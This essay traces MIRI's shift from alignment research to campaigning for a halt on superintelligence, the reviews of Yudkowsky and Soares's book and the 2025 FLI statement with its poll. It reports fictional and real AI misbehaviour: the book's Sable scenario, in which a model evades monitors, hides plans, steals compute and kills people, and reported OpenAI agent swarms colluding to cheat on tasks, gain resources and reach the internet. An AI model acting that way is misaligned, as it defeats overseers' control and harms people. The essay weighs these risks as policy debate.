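In January 2024, after about twenty years of work on alignment, MIRI announced that its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop if it lacked the safeguards for its next models, but MIRI believed that nobody had the safeguards for superintelligence or would have them in time.

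### Earlier changes of plan

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI (2024), it assumed then that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After studying the problem properly, Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It still seems to have meant to build such an AI itself. Until 2006, its tax filings gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

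From about 2006 MIRI spent several years building communities, including the rationalists, that might help prevent human extinction. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", theoretical research on how an ideal agent would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new line of alignment research that involved much more engineering. Three years later Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, though they had nothing to replace it with.

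MIRI's own research had failed, and Yudkowsky had a low opinion of the rest of the field too. In late 2021 he wrote that almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems in favour of projects that were sure to end in a publishable paper. He saw no way out "through hard work alone" and thought people could only prepare for a miracle, by which he meant that he might be wrong about the problem in some way that helped.

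### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky wrote his "Death with Dignity" post for April Fools' Day 2022 and presented it as MIRI's new strategy. He argued that humanity was almost certain to fail, so people should try to help it die with slightly more dignity. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is a joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course", but the rest of his reply makes it fairly clear that he is serious.

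He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds is worth one "bit" of dignity, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. The plan with the higher chance of survival still scores higher, but the measure also gives a reachable goal to people who expect humanity to lose.

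In much of the post, Yudkowsky warned against wishful planning. Some people assume that a doubtful scheme will work because, if it doesn't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky objected that they never stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also ruled out lying for the cause, because if some unexpected hope appeared, nobody would believe the liars when they asked for help.

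He wrote that he had tried for years to avoid panicking people, and that it hadn't particularly worked. He argued that everyone might as well speak plainly, since there was no good plan left for a panic to disrupt. MIRI based its communications on this idea two years later. But in 2022 he didn't expect plain speech to save anyone, because he thought other companies would carry on if the careful ones stopped.

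Many readers took the post as a surrender. A MIRI colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke and that MIRI had adopted no such policy, though the gloom was sincere. The colleague added that not everyone on staff shared the gloom. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but calls the slogan "demotivating and depressing". Yet one reader wrote that the post had persuaded them to try to solve alignment themselves, because they could no longer assume that experts would do it.

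### Why MIRI turned to governments

Malo Bourgon succeeded Soares as MIRI's chief executive in October 2023, and Soares became president. In the January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was changing direction because it had lost hope in technical work and become more hopeful about politics.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and they now found it more plausible that developers could reach AGI with few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Meanwhile, Bourgon told a US Senate forum that alignment might take a "multi-generational" research effort. If both estimates are roughly right, alignment will come decades too late unless somebody delays AGI.

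The hope in politics came from the public response in 2023. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out, the heads of the leading companies had signed the statement on extinction, and Yudkowsky's TIME article had met with more sympathy than MIRI expected. Bourgon was also struck by the Senate forum, where majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. He would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. But nobody at the forum had to vote for anything, and the governments that had begun to discuss extinction had not stopped any training runs.

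MIRI set itself three objectives:

- Policy: raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, until people understand such systems far better and can keep them from malicious or careless users.
- Communications: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
- Research: keep up some technical alignment research, along with research that helps the other two.

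Bourgon expected MIRI to prioritize policy and communications over research. He wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This is the reasoning of "Death with Dignity", applied to a plan that Yudkowsky had nearly ruled out in 2022. Bourgon thought the work might also help later, if a serious but survivable AI disaster suddenly made governments willing to act.

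As a fallback, MIRI wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Thomas Larsen had proposed something similar in the EA Forum's debate on a pause. A government can accept an off switch without believing that today's models are dangerous, so it is much easier to ask for than a halt, though the British government still rejected a version of it in 2026. An off switch also helps only if somebody uses it in time, and Yudkowsky's TIME article gave reason to doubt that anyone would.

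### What the time would be for

MIRI said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity gave up superintelligence forever. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people were not smart enough to solve alignment and shouldn't be attempting it. They wanted humanity to use a halt to make people smarter, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Bourgon noted that this plan would also spare regulators from judging when AI was safe enough to continue. Other MIRI staff had more hope in ordinary alignment research.

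On the EA Forum, one reader asked whether it would then be better to work on mind uploading directly. Another replied that uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI perhaps only a few years. A third feared that an uploaded person, who would think far faster than everyone else and have vastly more power, might accidentally destroy humanity. If uploading is many decades away, the halt Yudkowsky and Soares wanted would have to last that long and would face all the difficulties of a very long pause that Barnett had described in 2023.

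### Dissent over research

In the update, MIRI included an objection from Lisa Thiergart, who ran its research programme. She agreed that public communication could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better at research than at anything else and should keep putting substantial effort into it. She wanted MIRI to produce work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a system meets them, and to make technical arguments to government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from persuading those people than from "substantial regulatory success" in the next one to three years.

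Nearly three years later, no government had agreed to a halt, so she was right to expect little from regulation. It is less clear whether her own plan would have done better. The companies paused some training in 2026, but mostly after their systems had attacked somebody, and nobody has shown that technical arguments had much influence.

A commenter on LessWrong thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too early. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to it, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century searched for the ether for decades because they all assumed absolute rest, until Einstein dropped the assumption. An outsider to MIRI's way of thinking might make similarly sudden progress. With so few attempts, failure so far is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. But MIRI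 doubted that it would be solved in time, and no one can count on a breakthrough coming soon enough.

One EA Forum user predicted that MIRI would fail in politics but still succeed in discouraging people from technical research. MIRI's own departure was a small loss to that research. Roko, an EA Forum user who looked up MIRI's filings, found only 11 people on the payroll at the end of 2022. The effect on other researchers could be larger, because many young ones had entered the field through Yudkowsky's writing and might believe him when he called their work hopeless, though nobody seems to have counted how many did.

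Another reader feared that if MIRI kept telling the public that alignment was hard, and researchers then made progress or seemed to, nobody would listen to its other warnings. A MIRI employee replied that the claim was true and that MIRI's position depended on it, though not on it alone. Without it, the employee would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". This ties the case for a halt to a technical question that outsiders find very hard to judge.

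### "Shut it down"

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published its communications strategy in May 2024. In it, MIRI summed up its objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that the major powers should halt frontier AI development everywhere while there was still time (MIRI, 2024). Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not shift it.

She feared that politicians, who build coalitions by trading concessions, would weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it did nothing. She reasoned that they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone, including their own children, so MIRI had to tell them that. She also thought it helped to have MIRI's proposals under discussion, even if they weren't universally popular.

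Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save MIRI's credibility for when it mattered. She gave three reasons for refusing. Plenty of organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Audiences were tired of political talk and knew when somebody was manipulating them. And nobody would take measures as drastic as MIRI wanted after hearing the danger played down. She accepted that some people would dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it.

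Duleba offered no evidence that bluntness works better than tact, and a commenter asked why she believed it. The best evidence for it so far is that ControlAI later got British politicians to sign a statement that mentioned extinction, but the statement called for binding regulation, which is far short of a worldwide shutdown. A member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI commented on Duleba's post that the off switch was by then just inside the Overton window. The body's interim report had a sentence about off switches, but the rest of it assumed that AI would not matter much soon.

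MIRI most wanted to reach politicians and their staff, then their advisers, especially on national security, and then the general public. It didn't expect to win over most AI experts. It also planned to keep arguing with highly technical readers, partly so that they would hold it to a high standard. It left protests to others. It wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky because too much already depended on his time and energy.

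Some readers questioned whether MIRI was as candid as it claimed. One thought an AI that took over the world was less than 50% likely to kill every human. That reader pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had mentioned odd exceptions, such as an AI that stored people's minds and sold them to aliens a billion years later, and suggested saying instead that AI "might violently takeover the world". Duleba replied that this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which plucky humans win, and that discussing the aliens wasn't "a useful way to spend weirdness points". Another commenter pointed out that she had just promised not to ration weirdness. The criticism was fair but minor, since hardly anyone would find the aliens reassuring. The doubt about whether everyone would die matters more, because MIRI told the public as a plain fact that everyone would.

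### Doubts about MIRI's forecasts

Matthew Barnett, who had argued in the 2023 debate that a pause might become permanent, wrote the longest critique of the May strategy. He put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. He objected that their arguments relied on analogies and couldn't be tested, because they yielded no specific predictions about what would happen before a catastrophe. He wrote that MIRI had made no major correct prediction about AI in twenty years, and questioned why governments should shut down an industry on its word.

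Another commenter criticized Yudkowsky's predictions more harshly, saying he had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI in something like a basement, had mocked the neural networks that now dominate the field, and had played down the importance of computing power. The commenter also thought chatbots that mostly do what people ask were a surprise to anyone who had believed MIRI's older stories about literal-minded genies.

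Yudkowsky usually answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Readers supplied examples. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a one-minute half-life will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. A human can't predict the moves of the best chess program but can be sure it will win.

These examples are sound, but physicists know the half-life because they have measured it, and chess programs have beaten people thousands of times. No one has comparable evidence about superintelligence. A commenter added that real forecasts of a distant event usually imply something about the time before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month.

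Jeremy Gillen had recently left MIRI, where he and Peter Barnett had written a report arguing that catastrophe was the default outcome. He said he couldn't predict from his argument how or when a company would build a dangerous AI, and that many of the argument's details could change without changing its conclusion. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that if an optimistic and a pessimistic theory make the same predictions until the day of the catastrophe, they are equally untestable. His logic was right, but it leaves both sides with their prior beliefs, and the side that wants to shut down an industry needs more than those to persuade a government.

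A different criticism is harder for MIRI to answer. If its staff became more pessimistic after seeing GPT-4, as Bourgon wrote, a less impressive GPT-4 should have made them more hopeful. They could therefore state in advance what results would raise or lower their estimates, and critics could check. Barnett later returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to critics who had told them that their work at the company Mechanize would destroy the world.

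Barnett might have opposed a shutdown even if MIRI's forecasting record had been excellent. When a reader asked him why a 20% chance of extinction wasn't enough reason to stop, he replied that a pause would mostly postpone the risk without reducing it, while people alive now would lose the longer and richer lives that AI could give them.

### What MIRI built

MIRI spent most of 2024 hiring. It published so little about its work that an EA Forum user asked why anyone should donate, and an employee admitted that MIRI had mostly been "revving up". Duleba had earlier been asked how MIRI would measure the success of its communications, and answered, half joking, that the only concrete measure that really mattered was whether humanity survived.

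Harlan Stewart, MIRI's new newsletter writer, announced a technical governance team in April 2024. The team, initially Thiergart and Peter Barnett, was to study the technical side of regulation, including the weaknesses of responsible scaling policies. Thiergart had asked for similar research in her dissent, but MIRI intended the team's work to support a halt.

By December 2025 the team had published a research agenda on building an off switch and a draft of an international agreement, and had taken part in the European Union's working groups on its code of practice for AI. Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. According to MIRI (2025), the team had until then worked mostly on large questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI, and was only beginning to write specific measures that a politician could put into a bill.

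The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who had spent much of the year on their book. MIRI's impression was that its conversations with policymakers were "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier, though it said it didn't yet know how much action would follow. Duleba had admitted in 2024 that the team was weak at commenting on current events. In 2026, with new donations that roughly tripled its reserves, MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

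Technical alignment research shrank much further than the January 2024 update suggested. In that update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team. By June, a reader of the newsletter was complaining that MIRI would no longer support Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others who worked on agent foundations. The reader asked why MIRI would stop paying for the research that a pause was supposed to leave time for. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work. At the end of 2025, MIRI described its remaining in-house alignment work as "a small amount", and it counted most of its governance work as research in its 2026 budget.

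## The book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its reviewers

After MIRI decided to seek public support for a halt, its two best-known researchers wrote a book for people who had never followed the subject. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) defend at length the premises that Yudkowsky had mostly asserted in TIME. Both had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but Datta (2026) notes in a review with the same title as the book that they considered it a severe understatement.

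Yudkowsky had won over a large audience before, with a very long Harry Potter story meant to teach clear thinking. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that he and others thought it was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time. But hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students at MIT who privately admit that it led them to AI safety. The new book is under 300 pages and asks readers to support a worldwide ban.

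### The argument in seven steps

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They adjust a huge neural network until it behaves well, and they can't say why it gives a particular answer.
2. A capable enough system comes to want things, in the sense that it steers towards some outcomes and away from others.
3. It won't want what its makers intended, because they train its behaviour and its goals form only as a by-product.
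4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and influence and to avoid being switched off, which brings it into conflict with people.
5. AI will keep improving until it surpasses people at everything, and it would then easily win that conflict.
6. Developers can't rely on trial and error, because nobody would survive the first failure with a system able to take over.
7. Therefore, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, so nobody should build it.

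Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their effort on step 3. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a sex drive and a taste for sweet food, which served that purpose on the savannah. Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss summary of the book, gives contraception as their example of what happens when the environment changes, since people can now satisfy the sex drive without passing on their genes.

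They then imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. If it became superintelligent, it might cage people and force them to chat. It might also prefer artificial partners, or strings of nonsense that register as more engaging than any conversation. They offer these outcomes as examples, not predictions, to argue that nobody could have guessed the result from the training target, just as nobody could have guessed from natural selection that some humans would become celibate monks.

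Evolution is a real example of step 3, so step 3 can happen. It's weaker evidence that step 3 must happen with AI, because engineers can inspect and correct a system during training and evolution could not.

### What the authors ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty banning further AI progress, and they expect the ban to last for decades. Governments would enforce it much as in Yudkowsky's 2023 plan. Unlike that plan, the treaty would also ban research that makes training cheaper.

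They ask much less of individual politicians, who need only say they would join a halt if enough other powers did. They ask journalists to cover the danger well, and everyone else to talk to people they know, protest and vote.

Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Soares spent too long on how to police a ban, because countries that agree on arms control have managed to enforce it before. He wanted to know how they would get countries to agree. The conditional promise partly answers this, since nobody who makes it gives up anything until the others have joined, but somebody still has to persuade politicians to make it.

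### Reviewers who share the worry

Alexander mainly disputes step 6, because he expects developers to have some warning. In the middle part of the book, a company runs its new model, Sable, on all its chips for 16 hours, using a fictional technique that makes the model smarter the more chips it has. Sable learns to evade its monitors and hides its plans in the version the company will release. Its copies steal money and computing power, then spread a disease that causes cancer so that people will give Sable more computing power to look for cures, and people die once Sable no longer needs them.

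Alexander suspected that the authors had added the technique so that one AI could turn dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. He expects many competing systems to improve over years, giving developers a chance to catch some of them misbehaving. He puts the risk of catastrophe below 25% and would wait until the danger is clearer to decide about drastic measures, while pressing companies to be more open now. But he thought the treaty was proportionate to what the authors believe, and he recommended the book to ordinary readers.

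Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered the complaint about Sable in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that the authors had copied the 16-hour run from o3, an OpenAI model that had just done unexpectedly well on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. He added that Sable then stalls at about human level, so the story doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence. The o3 precedent makes the technique less far-fetched, but the reply doesn't fully answer Alexander, because Sable gets better at conspiracy as well as puzzles in a single night, and o3's improvement was in puzzles.

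William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, disputed steps 3, 4 and 6 in a short review on Twitter. On step 3, he thought current systems were imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned, and that engineers had tools evolution lacked. On step 4, he suggested that even a misaligned superintelligence might prefer making a deal with people to risking a grab for power, if it was cautious and kept its promises. On step 6, he expected people to align a system slightly stronger than today's, then use it to help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

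Bensinger replied that taking control might be the cautious choice for an AI, since people could otherwise build a rival that threatened it. He added that an AI would have no reason to keep a promise once it could safely break it. To argue against MacAskill's gradual approach, he imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army eventually becomes large enough for a coup, and the general's good behaviour before then is little evidence of what he'll do afterwards.

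The comparison shows that slow progress doesn't remove the dangerous moment. But a ruler could learn something from watching a general with fifty soldiers, and MacAskill's plan depends on developers learning enough in a similar way. Bensinger accepts that present alignment work is relevant but thinks it won't be enough. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of that, especially when future AI systems could help. Bensinger answered that an AI weak enough to trust will probably be too weak to solve the problem. That is plausible but speculative, since nobody has built these systems yet.

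Bensinger also misread MacAskill as more or less telling governments to do nothing. MacAskill replied that he supported monitoring computing power and thought it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future". He leaned slightly towards speeding AI up for now, because he thought that if AI systems began to improve themselves earlier, while chips were scarcer, the process would take longer and society would have more time to react. So MacAskill favours restraint later, when AI is doing most AI research.

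The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris also rejects step 6. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he wrote that there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk on the path to superintelligence, and that most effort should go into using them. He called the book's first two parts the best explanation of the danger for a general audience and advised readers to skip the third, on policy. He nonetheless told Bensinger that more modest claims, such as that a slowdown would be good in principle, mattered most for decisions. He complained that the authors had emphasised a much stronger claim and failed to justify it.

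Kelsey Piper reviewed the book in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* and thought the only question that mattered was whether its central claim was correct. A commenter who compared her review with MacAskill's and Shlegeris's couldn't find a specific objection that all three shared. They came closest in wanting a better answer to the plan of aligning AI one stage at a time. Shlegeris replied that the three held similar views but had stressed different parts of them.

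A reviewer at the newsletter Changing Lanes objected to an earlier step, step 2, saying that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review as *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer added evidence from Anthropic against this objection. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the author, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The models were evidently steering towards an outcome, as step 2 predicts, but that outcome was sparing someone from punishment, so the experiment doesn't support step 4.

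Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, was less forgiving than Alexander's or Shlegeris's. She wrote that some people in AI safety were tempted to welcome anything that drew attention to the risk, but argued that details matter. According to Collier, more mainstream safety organisations think MIRI is rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that nobody can implement and that would wreck the world economy.

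*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book's publication. It describes swarms of OpenAI's agents that cooperated over the summer to cheat on tasks, gain resources and reach the internet. These incidents support steps 3 and 4, since OpenAI didn't intend any of this and the agents sought resources as a means to other ends. They also count somewhat against the idea that developers will get no warning, because people survived, investigated and in some cases paused training, as Alexander and Shlegeris had expected. The best answer in *One Year Closer* is that OpenAI didn't disclose much until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August how bad the incidents had been, which made the warning less useful.

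### Accepting the policy without the certainty

Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Alexander guessed that people at MIRI put it at about 95–99%. Readers can reach estimates that far apart without disagreeing strongly about any single step of the argument.

The title's claim requires high confidence in each of steps 2 to 6. If the steps are independent and all have to be true for everyone to die, a reader who thinks each is 99% likely gets a 95% chance of extinction. The chance falls to 59% if each step is 90% likely and to 15% if each is 68% likely, so a reader can find every step more likely than not and still reject the title. The steps aren't independent, since a system that strongly seeks power is also harder to correct, so this calculation probably makes the total too low.

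Bensinger argued that a 10% risk should be enough. He wrote that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that someone who had to take that plane to escape a war zone would at least be loud about how desperate the choice was. MacAskill answered that somebody could consistently believe in a 10% risk that only a global moratorium would reduce, but that he didn't know anyone who did. People with lower estimates usually think other measures work too, and this belief affects what they do at least as much as the estimate does.

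An example with invented numbers shows the difference. One reader puts the risk at 15% and thinks a halt would cut it to 5%, but that a year of campaigning would raise the chance of a halt by only one percentage point. The campaign would then reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If the same work on safety testing would reduce it by half a point, this reader should work on testing instead, while still voting for a halt if given the chance. Another reader puts the risk at 95%, expects a halt to cut it to 45%, and thinks testing achieves nothing. For this reader, the same campaign would reduce the risk by half a point, and there is no better option.

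The first reader can also support the less demanding parts of the authors' policy. Monitoring chips and promising to join a treaty if others do would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, and would make it possible to stop AI development if it turned out to be large. Bensinger said agreement on such points was "overwhelmingly more important" to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. Shlegeris thought it fair for reviewers to answer the claim the authors had chosen to emphasise.

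Another reader may accept the 15% and still reject a halt, even one that governments were ready to sign. Barnett had already argued that a delay mostly postpones the risk while people now alive lose the benefits. MacAskill feared that badly designed controls would concentrate control of AI and make it easier for a small group to seize power. Alexander argued that people also warn of disaster from falling sperm counts and dying insects, and that it's hard to be more than 90% sure that any one of these warnings is wrong. Transforming society in response to every such warning would do a lot of harm, as governments did when they forcibly sterilised millions of people for fear of overpopulation. Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than most of these, but he admits he has no short proof of it.

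MacAskill also worried that the demand for a ban drives away people who would help in other ways. He described one conversation, from before the book came out, with someone who took the risk very seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. The person equated AI safety with stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing about it. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was largely responsible.

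### How far the book reached

The book sold well at first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported that it had reached number eight among non-fiction titles on Apple Books and number two in Britain. It appeared on the New York Times bestseller list dated 5 October 2025, according to the book's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, and The New Yorker and The Guardian both named it among their best books of the year. The sales rankings are relative to other books selling at the time, so they don't show how many people read the book or agreed with it.

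The book drew praise from Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who already shared the authors' fears, but also from Whoopi Goldberg, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, cites favourable reactions from national security professionals and former officials as a sign that the time for open discussion had come. The authors concede there that the officials in Washington who agree with them can't solve the problem without many more allies.

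The book did not convince everyone it reached. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a chore to read, though the reviewer thought it should be a wake-up call. yomoyomo's review of the Japanese edition, *触媒としての人工知能* (2026), recounts the science writer Adam Becker's objection to step 4, that the authors project a billionaire's appetite for power and resources onto a machine. That may explain why the idea appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't refute the idea, because resources are useful for modest goals too.

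In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress. Two months later Senator Bernie Sanders published a film of his visit to Berkeley, where he asked Yudkowsky and Soares about the worst case. Yudkowsky said that AI would eventually discard people. When Sanders asked what that meant, Yudkowsky told him to take it to mean that everyone would die. The authors also spoke with conservatives. Soares discussed the book with The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, and the Republican Dan Crenshaw interviewed Yudkowsky.

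Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their ban on superintelligence at the start of September, so Sanders is the politician the authors are most likely to have influenced. But he had gone to Berkeley because he was already worried about AI, and ControlAI had also been lobbying Congress for a ban.

The book's effect became even harder to isolate on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports more than 150 million views for the post, and contrasts it with Yudkowsky's years of trying to convey the urgency "with little luck". That is harsh, given that Yudkowsky is a bestselling author, but an employee who resigns is harder to dismiss than a critic who has predicted doom for twenty years.

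By November, Amram (2026) had counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously (*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*). Amram had a chatbot grade the statements and then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives, so the House figure is less reliable. Making such a statement commits a politician to much less than supporting the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving.

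## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". In an introductory note, the institute defines superintelligence in the usual way and says that many leading companies hope to build it within a decade.

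The new demand differs from the old one in almost every respect:

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|--|--|--|
| Target | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | All AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Not stated |
| Start | Immediately | Not stated |
| Duration | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
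| Condition for resuming | Confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

Within months, it was clear that the companies had ignored the 2023 letter. It is harder to tell whether anyone has ignored the 2025 statement, because it sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should act. Governments are the obvious addressees, since only they can prohibit something by law, but the statement doesn't say which of them should act first.

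How much the statement requires of companies depends on when the reader expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is twenty years away can sign without wanting to stop any current project, while someone who expects it in three years may want to stop the next training run.

Stuart Russell, who signed, said the call was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition that scientists agree the system is safe, but the call also requires the public's consent.

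### Who signed

Reported signature counts vary widely because the number rose so fast. On the day of publication, The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800, The Daily Beast more than 2,000 and the Future of Life Institute more than 15,000. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 in late October. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from around the end of that month, gives almost 65,000 in its text. In July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as signed the pause letter, and about nine in ten signed in the first two weeks.

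Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's web copy of its launch announcement, lists people who rarely sign the same statements. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, the retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton headed the list of scientists.

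Their reasons differed as much as their politics. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The institute had included such worries in the text of its 2023 letter. This time it listed them, from job losses to extinction, in the introductory note, so signatories only had to agree on the demand.

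The newsletter mentions two AI executives who had also signed in 2023, Peng Zhang and Emad Mostaque, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It does not mention the heads of those companies. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but a prohibition would have banned what some of their companies had said they were trying to build.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Hunt, who had opened the debate on a moratorium in the House of Lords, saw no sign that the companies could arrange a pause themselves and wanted Britain to lead governments in arranging one.

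### What the poll asked

The institute released a poll with the statement to show that public buy-in was missing. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm first described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and told them that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

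The main result was that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. This included 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only the second group held the statement's position. On a separate question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, a position closer to that of the 2023 letter.

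Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were unsure and people who would let companies proceed through normal business processes.

The 5% figure also depends on how the question was asked. When the pollsters asked about several approaches one by one, 39% of the people who knew least about AI supported unrestricted development. That group was 15% of the sample, so those supporters alone were nearly 6% of everyone polled.

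Among the people who knew most about AI, 72% were opposed, compared with 49% of those who knew least. But the quiz that measured knowledge gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. People who know those things have more reason to worry, so the link between knowledge and opposition is partly a result of the quiz's design.

The poll also found that 67% of respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive, while only 23% thought something would prevent it. Since 64% opposed it, at least 31% must have both opposed and expected it. Many Americans therefore shared the assumption of inevitability that part of the AI safety community was giving up.

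### "Keep the Future Human"

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had already argued at length against the view that AGI was inevitable. Two years after the pause letter, his *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) called on governments to close the "gates" to both AGI and superintelligence.

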